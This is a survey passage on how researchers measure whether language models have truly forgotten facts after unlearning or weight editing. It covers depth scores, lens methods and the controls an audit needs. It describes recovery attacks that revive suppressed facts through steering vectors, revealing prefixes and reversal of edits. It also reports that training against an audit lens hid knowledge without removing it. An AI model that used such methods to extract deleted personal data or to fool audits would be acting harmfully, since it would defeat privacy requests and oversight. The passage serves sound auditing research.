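$$r_l = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta^{(2)}_l}{\Delta^{(1)}_l},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The score for one fact is the average of these ratios, with each layer weighted by its baseline loss:

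$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l}$$

The weights cancel the denominators of the ratios, so apart from the clipping, the score is the total loss in the second stage divided by the total loss in the first. A model's overall score is the mean over all facts.

### One fact, layer by layer

Lee and colleagues published the figures for "historical fiction" in a model trained with IdkDPO, which teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The table shows every second layer from layer 5. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the last.

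| Layer | Loss, retain-only donor | Loss, unlearned donor | Erasure ratio | Ratio from the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, patching in the retain-only model's state reduced the typical probability of an answer token to 27% of its normal value ($e^{-1.299}$), while patching in the unlearned model's state reduced it only to 74%. At layer 7, the patch made the answer slightly more likely, so the ratio is negative and clipping sets it to 0.

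For the five layers that count, the weighted average is

$$\frac{0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436}{0.053 + 0.346 + 0.838 + 1.299 + 1.713} = \frac{0.862}{4.249} \approx 0.20$$

The score is 0.209 when the layers omitted from the table are included. By this measure, training removed about a fifth of what separates the original model from one that never learned the fact. The same calculation with the logit lens instead of patching gave 0.801, which would suggest that the fact was mostly gone.

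### Why a fixed reader misses the fact

The logit lens applies the output matrix to every layer's states, although the matrix was trained on the final layer's states. If unlearning moves the information into a different direction, the matrix no longer detects it, even though later layers might.

Suppose the output matrix scores "historical fiction" by the first component of a two-dimensional state. The original state at some middle layer is $(3,0)$, so the lens gives a score of 3. Unlearning changes the state to $(0,3)$, and the lens gives 0. Suppose also that a later layer of the original model adds the second component to the first. If we patch $(0,3)$ into the original model, that layer turns it into $(3,3)$, and the answer scores 3 again. The unlearned state still contained the information, in a form that only the later layers could use.

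The lens figures for layer 13 show signs of such a shift. The answer's log-probability was 0.926 lower for the retain-only model's state than for the original model's, and 2.465 lower for the unlearned model's. The unlearned model's state therefore appeared to contain less information about the answer than the state of a model that had never learned it. At the last layer, patching and the lens are the same calculation because no layers remain to process the patched state.

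The logit lens is much more reliable on models that haven't undergone unlearning. Kim and colleagues compared it with the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which both need extra computation to fit, on a model fine-tuned on TOFU. The logit lens was the most accurate at identifying the layer where an answer had formed. It fails after unlearning because the training changes the model's hidden states, but the lens still decodes them in the same way.

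Patching has a related weakness because the recipient's later layers also have fixed weights and could fail to use a state that has changed radically. The unlearned model might still store the fact in a form that only its own later layers can decode.

### What the recipient might add

As in causal tracing, the original model, which receives the patched state, already knows the fact and could complete it from a hint such as the author's identity. The baseline stage deals with much of this problem. A retain-only model reads the same question, so its states also identify the author, and a layer counts only if that isn't enough for the original model to recall the fact. Still, an unlearned model's state might contain a partial cue that helps the original model but wouldn't help a model that had never learned the fact. A low score therefore shows that the unlearned model's states still support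 recall in a model that knows the fact. Patching those states into a retain-only model would show more directly whether they contain the answer.

Errors in the opposite direction are also possible, because a mismatch between two models can make a state from one disturb the other. *Represented but misread* (2026) patched states between a model's checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning. In one case, the patched base model's score fell to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's own −0.04. The depth score would count such a mismatch as forgetting. RMU could therefore get a high score by scrambling the hidden states, and the clipping hides how far they overshoot. Lee and colleagues recommend checking the model's usefulness for other purposes alongside the score.

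### Tests of the score

The first test checked whether the score falls in proportion to what a model has learned. Lee and colleagues used TOFU's 20-author forget set and compared models trained with zero, two, ten or all 20 of those authors left out. The 1B Llama models scored 0.002, 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000, close to the share of authors left out of each. The 3B and 8B models gave similar results. The last score is 1 by definition, because that model also served as the baseline.

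They then followed Dorna and colleagues' procedure with 30 models trained on the forget set and 30 trained without it. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, the highest of 20 measures. A threshold of 0.77 separated them best, and Lee and colleagues suggest using it to judge whether a model as a whole has forgotten the forget set. This test was easier than the score's intended task because the 60 models had either learned the facts or never seen them, and none had been trained to hide them.

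The researchers tested the score's stability on a second set of 150 models, produced by eight unlearning methods at various settings. They compressed each model to 4 bits, or trained it on the forget set for one more round, and measured how much the score changed. On a scale where 1 is perfectly stable, the score's stability was 0.968 under compression and 0.900 under retraining. The retraining figure compares the change in an unlearned model with the change in a retain-only model given the same training. Each measure was judged only on models that kept at least 80% of their utility and that the measure classified as unlearned, so the 20 measures were tested on somewhat different models.

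Many apparently successful models had low depth scores. Lee and colleagues picked the best configuration of each of eight methods based on memorisation, utility and resistance to membership tests. Only UNDIAL, at 0.871, and AltPO, at 0.816, passed the 0.77 threshold. AltPO trains the model to prefer invented alternative answers. NPO scored 0.619 and gradient difference 0.515.

A retain-only model is rarely available outside benchmarks, but the second stage can run without one. Averaging the second stage's losses over all layers ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). This would work for a fact such as the Space Needle's location if the original model is still available. It would show which of two edited models hides the fact more deeply, but not whether either matches a model that never learned it.

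### A model that only learned to say "I don't know"

The lowest scores came from IdkNLL, which simply fine-tunes a model to answer "I don't know" to questions in the forget set. Its configurations scored between 0.039 and 0.253. For one of them, Lee and colleagues broke the results down by the kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | Number of facts | Mean depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
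| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

The names, titles and other details that the model declined to give remained almost completely intact. Lee and colleagues suggest that training changes yes-or-no facts more deeply because "I don't know" works as a kind of negation of a yes-or-no answer, but has no connection in meaning to a person's name.

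The position of the answer could also explain this more simply. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, so the patch acts where the model has learned to begin a refusal. A name comes later, after teacher forcing has supplied words such as "The author's full name is" and bypassed the refusal, as it did for GUARD-IT's refusal control. If so, the 0.624 reflects the position of the answer more than how thoroughly the model forgot it. Comparing names at the start of an answer with names later on would distinguish the two explanations.

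### What other internal measures capture

Lee and colleagues tested three other measures based on the model's internals. The table also includes TOFU's Truth Ratio, which separated the 60 models better than any other output-based measure.

| Measure | Separation of the 60 models (AUC) | Stability, 4-bit compression | Stability, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
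| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

CKA measures representational similarity, meaning whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which uses it to study whether unlearning is reversible, gives the formula

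$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{Tr}(\tilde K_X \tilde K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(\tilde K_X^2)\,\text{Tr}(\tilde K_Y^2)}}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, and each $\tilde K$ records how similar every pair of inputs is within one model. Rotating all the states leaves CKA unchanged, so it avoids the logit lens's main problem. But it has no information about which differences concern the fact, and even brief training can rearrange the states.

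Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's loss on some text is to each weight. Low sensitivity can mean that training has reached a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Fisher information may help explain how a fact was unlearned, but it is only loosely related to whether the model can recall that fact.

Probes test whether a simple classifier can extract something from hidden states. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set, and found that they could still do so after unlearning. They then split the information about membership, $Y$, in the original model's states $B$ into two parts:

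$$I(Y;B) = \underbrace{I^{B}_{\text{unique}}}_{\text{unlearned}} + \underbrace{I_{\text{shared}}}_{\text{residual}}$$

The first part is present only in the original model, while the unlearned model still shares the second, called residual information. Two probes, one for each model, estimate this shared part and must agree in their predictions. In an 8B Llama model, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits of residual information and RMU left 0.08. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002, close to the zero expected of a model that never saw the data. Across three model families, residual information correlated with the success of later fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

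This approach works well for a deletion request, which concerns whether someone's data left a trace. It works less well for a single fact, because detecting membership doesn't show that the model still stores the answer. If a model refuses exactly the forgotten questions, its hidden states could reveal membership without containing the names and dates it refuses to give.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) run each question about a concept through the model twice, once with names and once paraphrased without them, and subtract the second hidden state from the first. The differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested, the differences clustered more tightly for questions about Harry Potter than for questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, whom the models had never seen.

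But the comparison isn't quite fair. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the 100 taken from it must concern at least five people, whereas the other questions all concerned one series of books. Differences between the authors' names could account for some of the scatter. After unlearning, hints in the prompt tended to recover less of the knowledge when the scatter was greater (correlation −0.51). The success of other attacks correlated with different geometric measures.

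### Does a deep score mean that the fact stays away?

If the depth score detects facts that a model is merely hiding, then models with low scores should recover them more readily. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, provide an independent test. Their own audit, J-Access, uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the later layers would transform a state before the output matrix reads it:

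$$z = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)$$

The matrix $J_l$ is the average effect of a small change at layer $l$ on a later layer, measured over ordinary text. On questions where the model does not state the answer, J-Access measures how often a word identifying the forgotten author is among the lens's top ten tokens. The result is scaled so that the retain-only model gets 0 and the original model gets 1.

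Song and colleagues applied it to 398 public models unlearned on TOFU. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access to the forgotten authors than the retain-only model did. J-Access and the depth score agreed fairly well, with a correlation of −0.72, which is negative because high access means shallow forgetting.

They then fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They counted a fact as revived if the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half.

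| Unlearned models | J-Access | Depth score | Revival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| IdkDPO | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Trained with no penalty on J-Access | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Trained with the strongest penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |

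The first five rows are good evidence for the depth score. The same method could leave a fact easy or nearly impossible to recover, depending on its settings, and the score distinguished the two cases.

The last two rows come from an experiment in which Song and colleagues trained models to lower their J-Access. The audit score fell, but the facts became easier to revive, so the training had only hidden the knowledge from the lens. The depth score barely changed, which correctly indicated that the extra training had removed nothing but didn't reflect the increase in revival. A developer who trained a model directly against the depth score might also improve the score without removing the facts.

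J-Access also did little or no better than chance at predicting which facts would return, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.56 for its two versions. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. Their comparison did not include the depth score's values for single facts, so a score of 0.9 for one person's name is not yet a reliable sign that the name will stay forgotten.

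### What the score would show for steering

All eight methods that Lee and colleagues studied change the weights. They did not test steering, so what follows is inference from how the score works.

To score a steered model, a researcher would take the donor states from a run with the steering vector on and patch them into the same model with the vector off. The two runs are identical until the steered layer, so patching the layers before it changes nothing and their erasure ratios are 0.

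A method such as SAKE, which acts only after the last layer, would therefore get a low score. Even if it suppressed the answer completely, the ratio would be 1 at the last layer and 0 at every other layer. With the baseline losses listed for "historical fiction", the score would be $1.713 / 4.249$, or about 0.40, and it would be lower if the missing layers were included. A model whose facts all scored like this would fall well below the 0.77 threshold, which is the correct result if the facts are only hidden.

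Steering at an early layer could score much higher. Turani and colleagues steer the 1B Llama model at layer 4 of 16, before most of the layers counted in the score. If the rotation kept the answer from forming, the patched states would lower the answer's probability at nearly every counted layer, perhaps as much as a retain-only model's states do, so the score could approach 1.

A high score would be harder to interpret for a steered model than for a retrained one, however. When training suppresses an answer in the late layers, patching an earlier state into the original model bypasses the suppression. A steered donor and its recipient have the same weights, and the patched state carries the effect of the vector, so the recipient's later layers would respond much as they did in the steered run. A vector that triggers a refusal from layer 4 onwards could thus lower the answer's probability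 at every later layer, even if the fact were still present in the states. A high score would be consistent with blocked recall but would not rule out a withheld answer. Steering with a random vector of the same length would at least show how much of the score comes from general disruption.

A steering vector leaves the model's weights unchanged. When it is off, the donor and recipient are the same model running the same prompt, so the patching score is 0. Turning the vector on can raise the score to nearly 1, and turning it off returns it to 0, without changing what the model has stored. The score therefore measures recall during a particular run.

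Finding out where a fact is stored requires experiments on the weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy the weights of single components from a specialised model into its base model and check whether the base model gains an ability. They argue that a component can look important in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though the ability is stored elsewhere. They tested instruction following. Testing facts this way would require copying the weights into a retain-only model, which is trained without those facts.

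So far, facts have been hard to revive in retrained models with high depth scores. This would not hold for steering, because switching off the vector brings the fact back whatever the score.

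## After editing or unlearning, can steering bring the old fact back?

Patching can show that a suppressed model's hidden states still contain a fact, but it takes a second model to read them. A recovery audit tests whether the suppressed model itself can still produce the fact. The auditor changes the prompt, the activations or part of an edited matrix, without supplying the answer, and counts how often the old answer returns. An attacker could do the same to a published model, so most of these studies are also security tests.

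In these audits, success is stronger evidence than failure. If the model gives correct answers again and nobody supplied them, its weights must still have stored them, unless it guessed. After a failed attempt, a different one might still recover the answers.

### An early audit with the logit lens

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used weight editors such as ROME to delete single facts from GPT-J and Llama-2. They then looked for each deleted answer with the logit lens, or by rewording the question. Each method could propose up to $B$ candidate answers, and it succeeded if the correct one was among them:

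$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i \in C_i]$$

where $y_i$ is the deleted answer to question $i$ and $C_i$ is the set of candidates. With 20 candidates, the lens found 38% of the answers and rewording found 29%.

Allowing 20 candidates makes sense for privacy, because a thief can try 20 passwords, and someone who asked a company to delete their work address would probably object if it still appeared in a list of 20. But finding the right answer among 20 candidates is weaker evidence that the model still stores the fact. A model that had never learned which country a town is in could easily include the right one in 20 guesses, so the 38% needs to be compared with the rate for such a model.

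Patil and colleagues also changed the editing objective so that it removed the answer from the middle layers as well as from the output. This reduced the lens's success rate from 38% to 2.4% without further damage to the model's knowledge, but the new objective worked less well against attacks it was not designed for. The 2.4% may also not mean that the facts were removed, because Song and colleagues later found that training a model against a lens hid facts without removing them.

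### Prompts that revive the old answer

An edited model can give the new answer when asked a question on its own, but the old answer when certain text comes first. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. For example, they used ROME to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in a Llama 3 model. The model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but with Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first.

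They tested three kinds of opening text, all based on the old answer: its Wikipedia summary, a repetition of it, and a question like the one above. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer. With all three editors, the model had given the new answer to every plain prompt.

| Editor | After a Wikipedia summary (%) | After a repetition (%) | After a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
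| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit, which does much better than ROME when edits accumulate, was the worst of the three in two columns. We can use the percentages to compare editors, but not to estimate how often an ordinary edit would fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had shown the problem.

The opening text also names or describes the old answer, and language models often repeat names from their recent input. A model that had never learned who was president might also output "Joe Biden" when given the question about him. A useful control would name someone else, such as Angela Merkel. If the edited model answered "Angela Merkel" just as often, the effect would be copying. If only Biden's name had this effect, the model's old knowledge would have to be contributing.

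### The role of late attention heads

To find where the reversal happens, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the plain prompt and patched in hidden states from a run with the opening text, one layer and position at a time.

Patching early layers at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely, but the logit lens still ranked the old answer below it at that position. Patching late layers at the prompt's last token made the old answer more likely than the new one. So the opening text seems to weaken the new fact in early layers, while the old answer enters in later layers through a separate path.

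The gate built into a ROME edit may explain the first effect. Text at the start of the prompt changes the subject's hidden state and therefore its key, so the gate may open less.

The second effect comes partly from attention. The researchers used the logit lens to find attention heads whose outputs gave the old answer a probability above 0.1, then set those outputs to zero.

| Model edited with ROME | Old answer, before and after (%) | New answer, before and after (%) |
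|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.2 → 35.6 | 16.5 → 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8 → 36.5 | 11.8 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.7 → 40.0 | 14.0 → 21.4 |

Removing the heads cut the old answer's probability by 28 to 38%, but the old answer was still more likely than the new one in all three models. The heads therefore explain only part of the reversal.

Xie and colleagues then split each head's output matrix into singular vectors, the separate directions in which the matrix can write. In one head of the Llama model, they kept only the 5% of vectors that contributed most to the old answer. The old answer then appeared among the lens's top five tokens in 64% of cases, and the new answer in 5%. They found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B models after unlearning. Removing the top 10% of these vectors reduced the average probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54% to 29%.

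Copying could explain these results too, because a head that copies "Biden" from earlier in the prompt also writes a vector that the lens decodes as "Biden". In their analysis for MEGA, Cao, Wang and Schütze found that late attention also promotes the *new* object after a successful edit, so these layers may carry whichever answer is available. ROME edits only a feed-forward matrix, so it never changed the heads. Superficial editing therefore shows that ROME leaves routes by which the model can still produce the old answer, but it is only weak evidence that the model still stores the old fact.

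### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Stronger evidence comes from *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (September 2026), which changes the edited weights rather than the activations. The researchers made 100 edits to a model, then tried to reverse 50 of them using only the edited model and the subjects and relations of those facts, without the old answers or the original weights.

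The method relies on an earlier finding that edits are concentrated in the largest singular components of the edited matrix. This is plausible because an edit has to be strong to override an existing fact. Removing all of these components restores much of the original behaviour, but it also reverses edits that should stay. The researchers therefore learned which entries within the components to shrink for the 50 chosen facts.

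They measured success by whether the next token matched the original model's for the reversed facts, and the edited model's for the facts that should stay edited. The table covers ROME edits from CounterFact.

| Model | Reversed facts: match with original, before (%) | After (%) | Kept edits: match with edited model, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21 | 96 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 84 | 90 |
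| Llama 3 8B | 28 | 76 | 84 |

The procedure never included the old answers, so they must have come from the edited model. For example, when asked for the language of the Swedish national anthem, the Llama model answered "Swedish" again after the reversal. This fits ROME's formula, which only adds a term to the original matrix. ROME changes what the matrix returns for one key, but the rest of the old association survives, so the edit masks the old fact more than it overwrites it.

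However, a matching token doesn't always mean the fact was recovered. For a prompt about restaurants near Hamilton Heights, the original and reversed models both continued with "the famous Sylvia's", so the token that counted as a match was "the". A match also counts when the original model was wrong.

Edits spread over several layers were harder to reverse. On Llama 3 8B, reversal raised the match with the original model from 21% to 59% for MEMIT and from 26% to 50% for AlphaEdit. These edits may remove more of the original behaviour, but the reversal method could also have limited the recovery. Its training target was a model with all the large components removed, which matched the original only 61% of the time for MEMIT and 51% for AlphaEdit.

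### A steering vector from other authors

Unlearning by training usually changes many weights at once, so auditors have no single added term to look for and have tried steering instead. In a 2024 audit described by Peleg and colleagues, Seyitoğlu and colleagues took the difference between a model's hidden states on questions that named a forgotten topic and its states on the same questions with the names removed. They added this difference back while the unlearned model ran, to try to reactivate what it had suppressed. This vector carries information about the topic's name, so it could act as a hint.

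*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by making the vector from facts about other people. The researchers translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on its invented authors, and trained the models to forget two of them. Most experiments used DPO, which here taught a model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Qwen's English score was 93 out of 100 before unlearning and fell by 90 points afterwards.

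To make the vector, they trained another copy of the fine-tuned model to forget different authors and measured the average change in its hidden states on questions about those authors. They then reversed that change in the model that had forgotten the original two. They used no questions about the original two to make the vector.

Steering restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size produced small, less consistent gains. Xiang and colleagues think a large random change can partly dilute the effect of unlearning.

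A vector made from English questions also restored some of the forgotten answers in the other four languages. The table shows the best recovery scores in three further tests. The first used a vector made from Chinese questions, and the other two replaced DPO with gradient ascent or NPO, neither of which trains the model to say "I don't know".

| Model and unlearning method | English (%) | Chinese (%) | German (%) | Russian (%) | Turkish (%) |
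|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO, vector from Chinese | 68 | 50 | 42 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 9B, gradient ascent | 56 | 81 | 42 | 62 | 52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, NPO | 69 | 63 | 58 | 66 | 51 |

These are upper limits for this kind of steering, because the researchers deliberately tuned its strength and location on the forgotten questions to estimate the worst possible leak. Making the vector also required the model from before unlearning. The developer would have that model, but an outsider with only the published weights would not, and anyone who did have it could ask it the questions directly. The experiment is therefore more useful for a developer's audit than for predicting a likely attack.

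### Why a shared direction points to suppression

Steering adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain the separate answers, such as that one author was born in Karachi and another writes historical fiction. If the model gets both right after steering, and didn't guess, the details must have come from its weights.

Xiang and colleagues describe the change that unlearning makes to the hidden state for question $i$ as

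$$\Delta_i = g + \varepsilon_i$$

where $g$ is the part shared by all questions and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to one of them. Steering can reverse only $g$.

Suppose a hidden state has two components, where the first identifies the answer and the second determines whether the model gives it. The states for two authors start at $(3,2)$ and $(1,2)$. If unlearning shifts both by $(0,-4)$, to $(3,-2)$ and $(1,-2)$, adding $(0,4)$ restores them. If unlearning instead sets the first component to zero, both states become $(0,2)$, and adding the same vector to both cannot restore the two original states.

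Real unlearning seems to combine a shift shared across questions with changes specific to each question. The shared shift stayed about the same size through most of the network, while the question-specific changes grew towards the output. This may be why steering restored only part of the knowledge. But the rest could also still be in the model, even though this particular vector didn't recover it.

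Results across languages support the same interpretation. One Qwen model learned about the authors only in Turkish, and it scored 99 on the forget set in Turkish and 11 in English. Training it to forget them in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Another model learned the facts only in English and did badly when answering German questions in German. Telling it to reply in English raised its score on those questions by 61 points. Models therefore seem to reach a fact through a representation that several languages share, and then fail to express it.

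Xiang and colleagues also compared hidden states before and after unlearning. In the language used for the original fine-tuning, the states were very similar for about the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged towards the end. This would be expected if unlearning mostly stops the model from expressing the answer, but the researchers caution that similar states don't prove the model is retrieving the same fact.

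The DPO results are the least surprising. If every forgotten question triggers "I don't know", the shared direction may mostly represent declining to answer, and reversing it would stop the refusals. The results for gradient ascent and NPO suggest the shared direction is more than a learned refusal. But all of these facts came from a short round of fine-tuning, and facts from a model's main training may respond differently.

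### When steering fails to recover the fact

Peleg and colleagues (November 2026) ran a broader set of attacks on knowledge learned in main training. They used five methods to make three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or William Shakespeare. Then they tried to recover the knowledge by steering, by giving hints in the prompt, and in two other ways. Gradient ascent was the only one of the five forgetting methods that consistently kept recovery by steering close to chance in all three models.

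This seems to contradict the table above, where steering recovered 42 to 81% after gradient ascent, but the models, facts and vectors all differed. Peleg and colleagues included an attack based on the 2024 method, which derives its vector from the forgotten topic, while Xiang and colleagues reversed a shift they had measured during unlearning. Xiang's vector therefore more closely matches the change that unlearning made. Gradient ascent can also ruin a model's general abilities, and a badly damaged model would fail to give the old answers however it was steered.

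In the models Peleg and colleagues studied, a greater spread in the hidden-state differences went with more recovery by steering (correlation 0.48) but less recovery by hints in the prompt. They suggest that scattered representations give steering more directions to exploit, while hints need one coherent direction. This explanation is speculative, and the link with steering was no longer significant when they looked only at models in which unlearning had clearly worked. A single measure is therefore unlikely to show whether a model will resist every kind of recovery.

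Other methods have held up under narrower tests. LUNAR held up when Shen and colleagues subtracted its vector, and a deep version of RMU held up when Song and colleagues retrained it. A developer might reasonably prefer these methods, but resisting one attack is weak evidence that a method will resist others.

### Hidden and weakened features in a toy model

Language models are too complicated for researchers to see exactly what remains of a fact. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) used a very small network in which they could trace every feature. They trained it to reproduce 16 input features from a hidden state with four components, and then to stop reproducing one feature, B.

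For an input that contains only B, with size $m$, the network computes

$$\text{output} = \max(0,\; q\,m + b)$$

where $q$ measures how strongly B affects its own output and $b$ is a bias. Suppose $q = 0.8$ and $b = -1$. The output is zero for any $m$ up to 1, so B seems to have gone. If the bias returns to $-0.1$, an input of size 0.5 gives 0.3, and B is visible again. In this case, B was **hidden**. If training had instead reduced $q$ to 0.01, the output would stay at zero even with the old bias, because B's signal had been **attenuated**, or weakened.

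When the researchers kept the part of the network that produces the hidden state fixed during suppression, restoring one bias raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815. The network then detected 36% of the inputs containing B, with about 1% false alarms. When they let that part change during suppression, B's contribution shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUC of only 0.501.

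Feature B's contribution shrank even when Samanta and colleagues trained only the other outputs. B took up space in the small hidden state and interfered with predictions for other features, so training that improved those predictions weakened B. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution stayed the same. By analogy, training a language model on its retain set might weaken a suppressed fact if that fact interferes with other answers, but the researchers do not claim that their results extend to language models.

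Even the weakened feature was not completely gone, since a flexible classifier could still detect B from the hidden state with an AUC of 0.72. Adding a little noise reduced the AUC to chance. So even in a network this simple, if one recovery method fails, that is poor evidence that the feature was deleted.

Another of their interventions, replacing the negative scores with their absolute values, made B's output larger without recovering anything. The output rose more on inputs that did not contain B, and the AUC fell to 0.159. An auditor who tested only inputs containing B would have counted this as a success. In a language model, steering that makes the answer "Seattle" more likely is convincing only if the model doesn't also start to place the Eiffel Tower in Seattle.

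### The controls that a recovery audit needs

A steered model might give the right answer because the vector contained it, or because the steering made the model start guessing. Different controls address these possibilities:

| Possible objection | Control |
|---|---|
| The vector contained the answer | Make the vector from some facts and test it on others |
| Any large disturbance would have worked | Use random vectors of the same length |
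| The model guessed | Steer a retain-only model with the same vector |
| The prompt supplied the answer | Name a different wrong answer in the prompt |
| The auditor tuned the settings to the test | Choose them on separate facts |
| Steering favours one answer everywhere | Include questions with other correct answers |

Xiang and colleagues used held-out facts and random vectors, which deal well with the first two objections. But a random vector doesn't rule out guessing, because the model may still output "I don't know" instead of a guess. The vector made from other authors might remove that refusal, and the model could then get some answers right by luck or from clues in the question.

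A retain-only model provides the missing comparison, because anything it gets right must come from guessing, general knowledge or the vector. If $A_O$ is the original model's accuracy, $A_U$ the steered unlearned model's and $A_R$ the steered retain-only model's, the recovered share is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_U - A_R}{A_O - A_R}$$

Suppose the original model scores 93, and steering raises the unlearned model from 3 to 48. The uncorrected recovery is $45/90$, or 50%. If the retain-only model scores 15 when steered with the same vector, the corrected recovery is $33/78$, or 42%. If the retain-only model also scores 48, the corrected recovery is zero.

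Without a retain-only model, an auditor could ask the steered model about people who don't exist, much as Peleg and colleagues used TOFU's invented authors. If it confidently invents birthplaces for them, its answers about real people need more scrutiny. Itai and colleagues saw this kind of failure when steering a model away from refusal made it invent an actress.

The evidence is also stronger when the answers are hard to guess. A model can guess half of all yes-or-no answers and has a fair chance of guessing a novelist's genre, but it is very unlikely to guess an unusual full name or an exact date. If a steered model gets many such details right, and the vector was built from data about unrelated people, guessing is no longer a plausible explanation.

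## What does steering cost to run, compared with weight editing?

Suppressing a fact takes work at four stages: preparing the model, adding the fact to the set to be suppressed, answering each later query, and restoring the fact if someone asks for it back. Weight editing takes the most work when a developer adds a fact, because every edit needs its own small optimisation, but the edited model then runs at normal speed. Steering can reduce the work of adding facts, but its extra code has to run for as long as the facts must stay suppressed.

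### How long does one edit take?

ROME spends most of its time searching for $v_*$, the value that makes the model answer "Paris". It runs the prompt through the model, calculates how a small change to the value would change the output, adjusts the value and repeats. Before the first edit, a developer must also compute the matrix $C$ once for each edited layer by running a sample of Wikipedia text through the model.

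*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) timed ten editing methods on Llama-2-7B. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edited three code-writing models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters to stop them recommending outdated functions. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reported the time for ten edits to Llama 3 8B, about 211 seconds for ROME. The table divides that paper's figures by ten to give the time per edit.

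| Seconds per edit | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 12.0 | 9.7 | 16.1 |
| Lin and colleagues, 1.3B to 3B code models | 7.6 | More than ROME | More than ROME |
| Fu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 21.1 | 18.3 | 19.9 |

Model size explains only part of the spread. Larger models take longer to edit because each step of the search runs the model again, but Llama 3 8B has only about a fifth more parameters than Llama-2-7B, and ROME took 75% longer on it. The rest probably comes from differences in hardware, the number of search steps and what the researchers included in the timing. Lin and colleagues used 25 steps on RTX 4090 graphics cards and took their choice of layers from earlier work, so their times include no causal tracing. If a benchmark counted the calculation of $C$ as part of the first edit, the average over ten edits would be much higher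 than the average over a thousand.

MEMIT was faster than ROME in two of the studies and slower in the third, so small speed differences between editors mean little. All these times are short for a single fact, but at 12 seconds each, 1,000 ROME edits take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

### Preparing a steering vector

Preparing GUARD-IT for the whole forget set took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one GPU. At 12 seconds per edit, ROME would need 40 minutes for the 200 questions in TOFU's 10-author forget set. GUARD-IT has to repeat its preparation for each new request, but it only runs the model forwards, without training it. A developer could probably save most of the preparation time by reusing the retain set's mean across requests, since TOFU's retain set is 19 times as large as the 10-author forget set.

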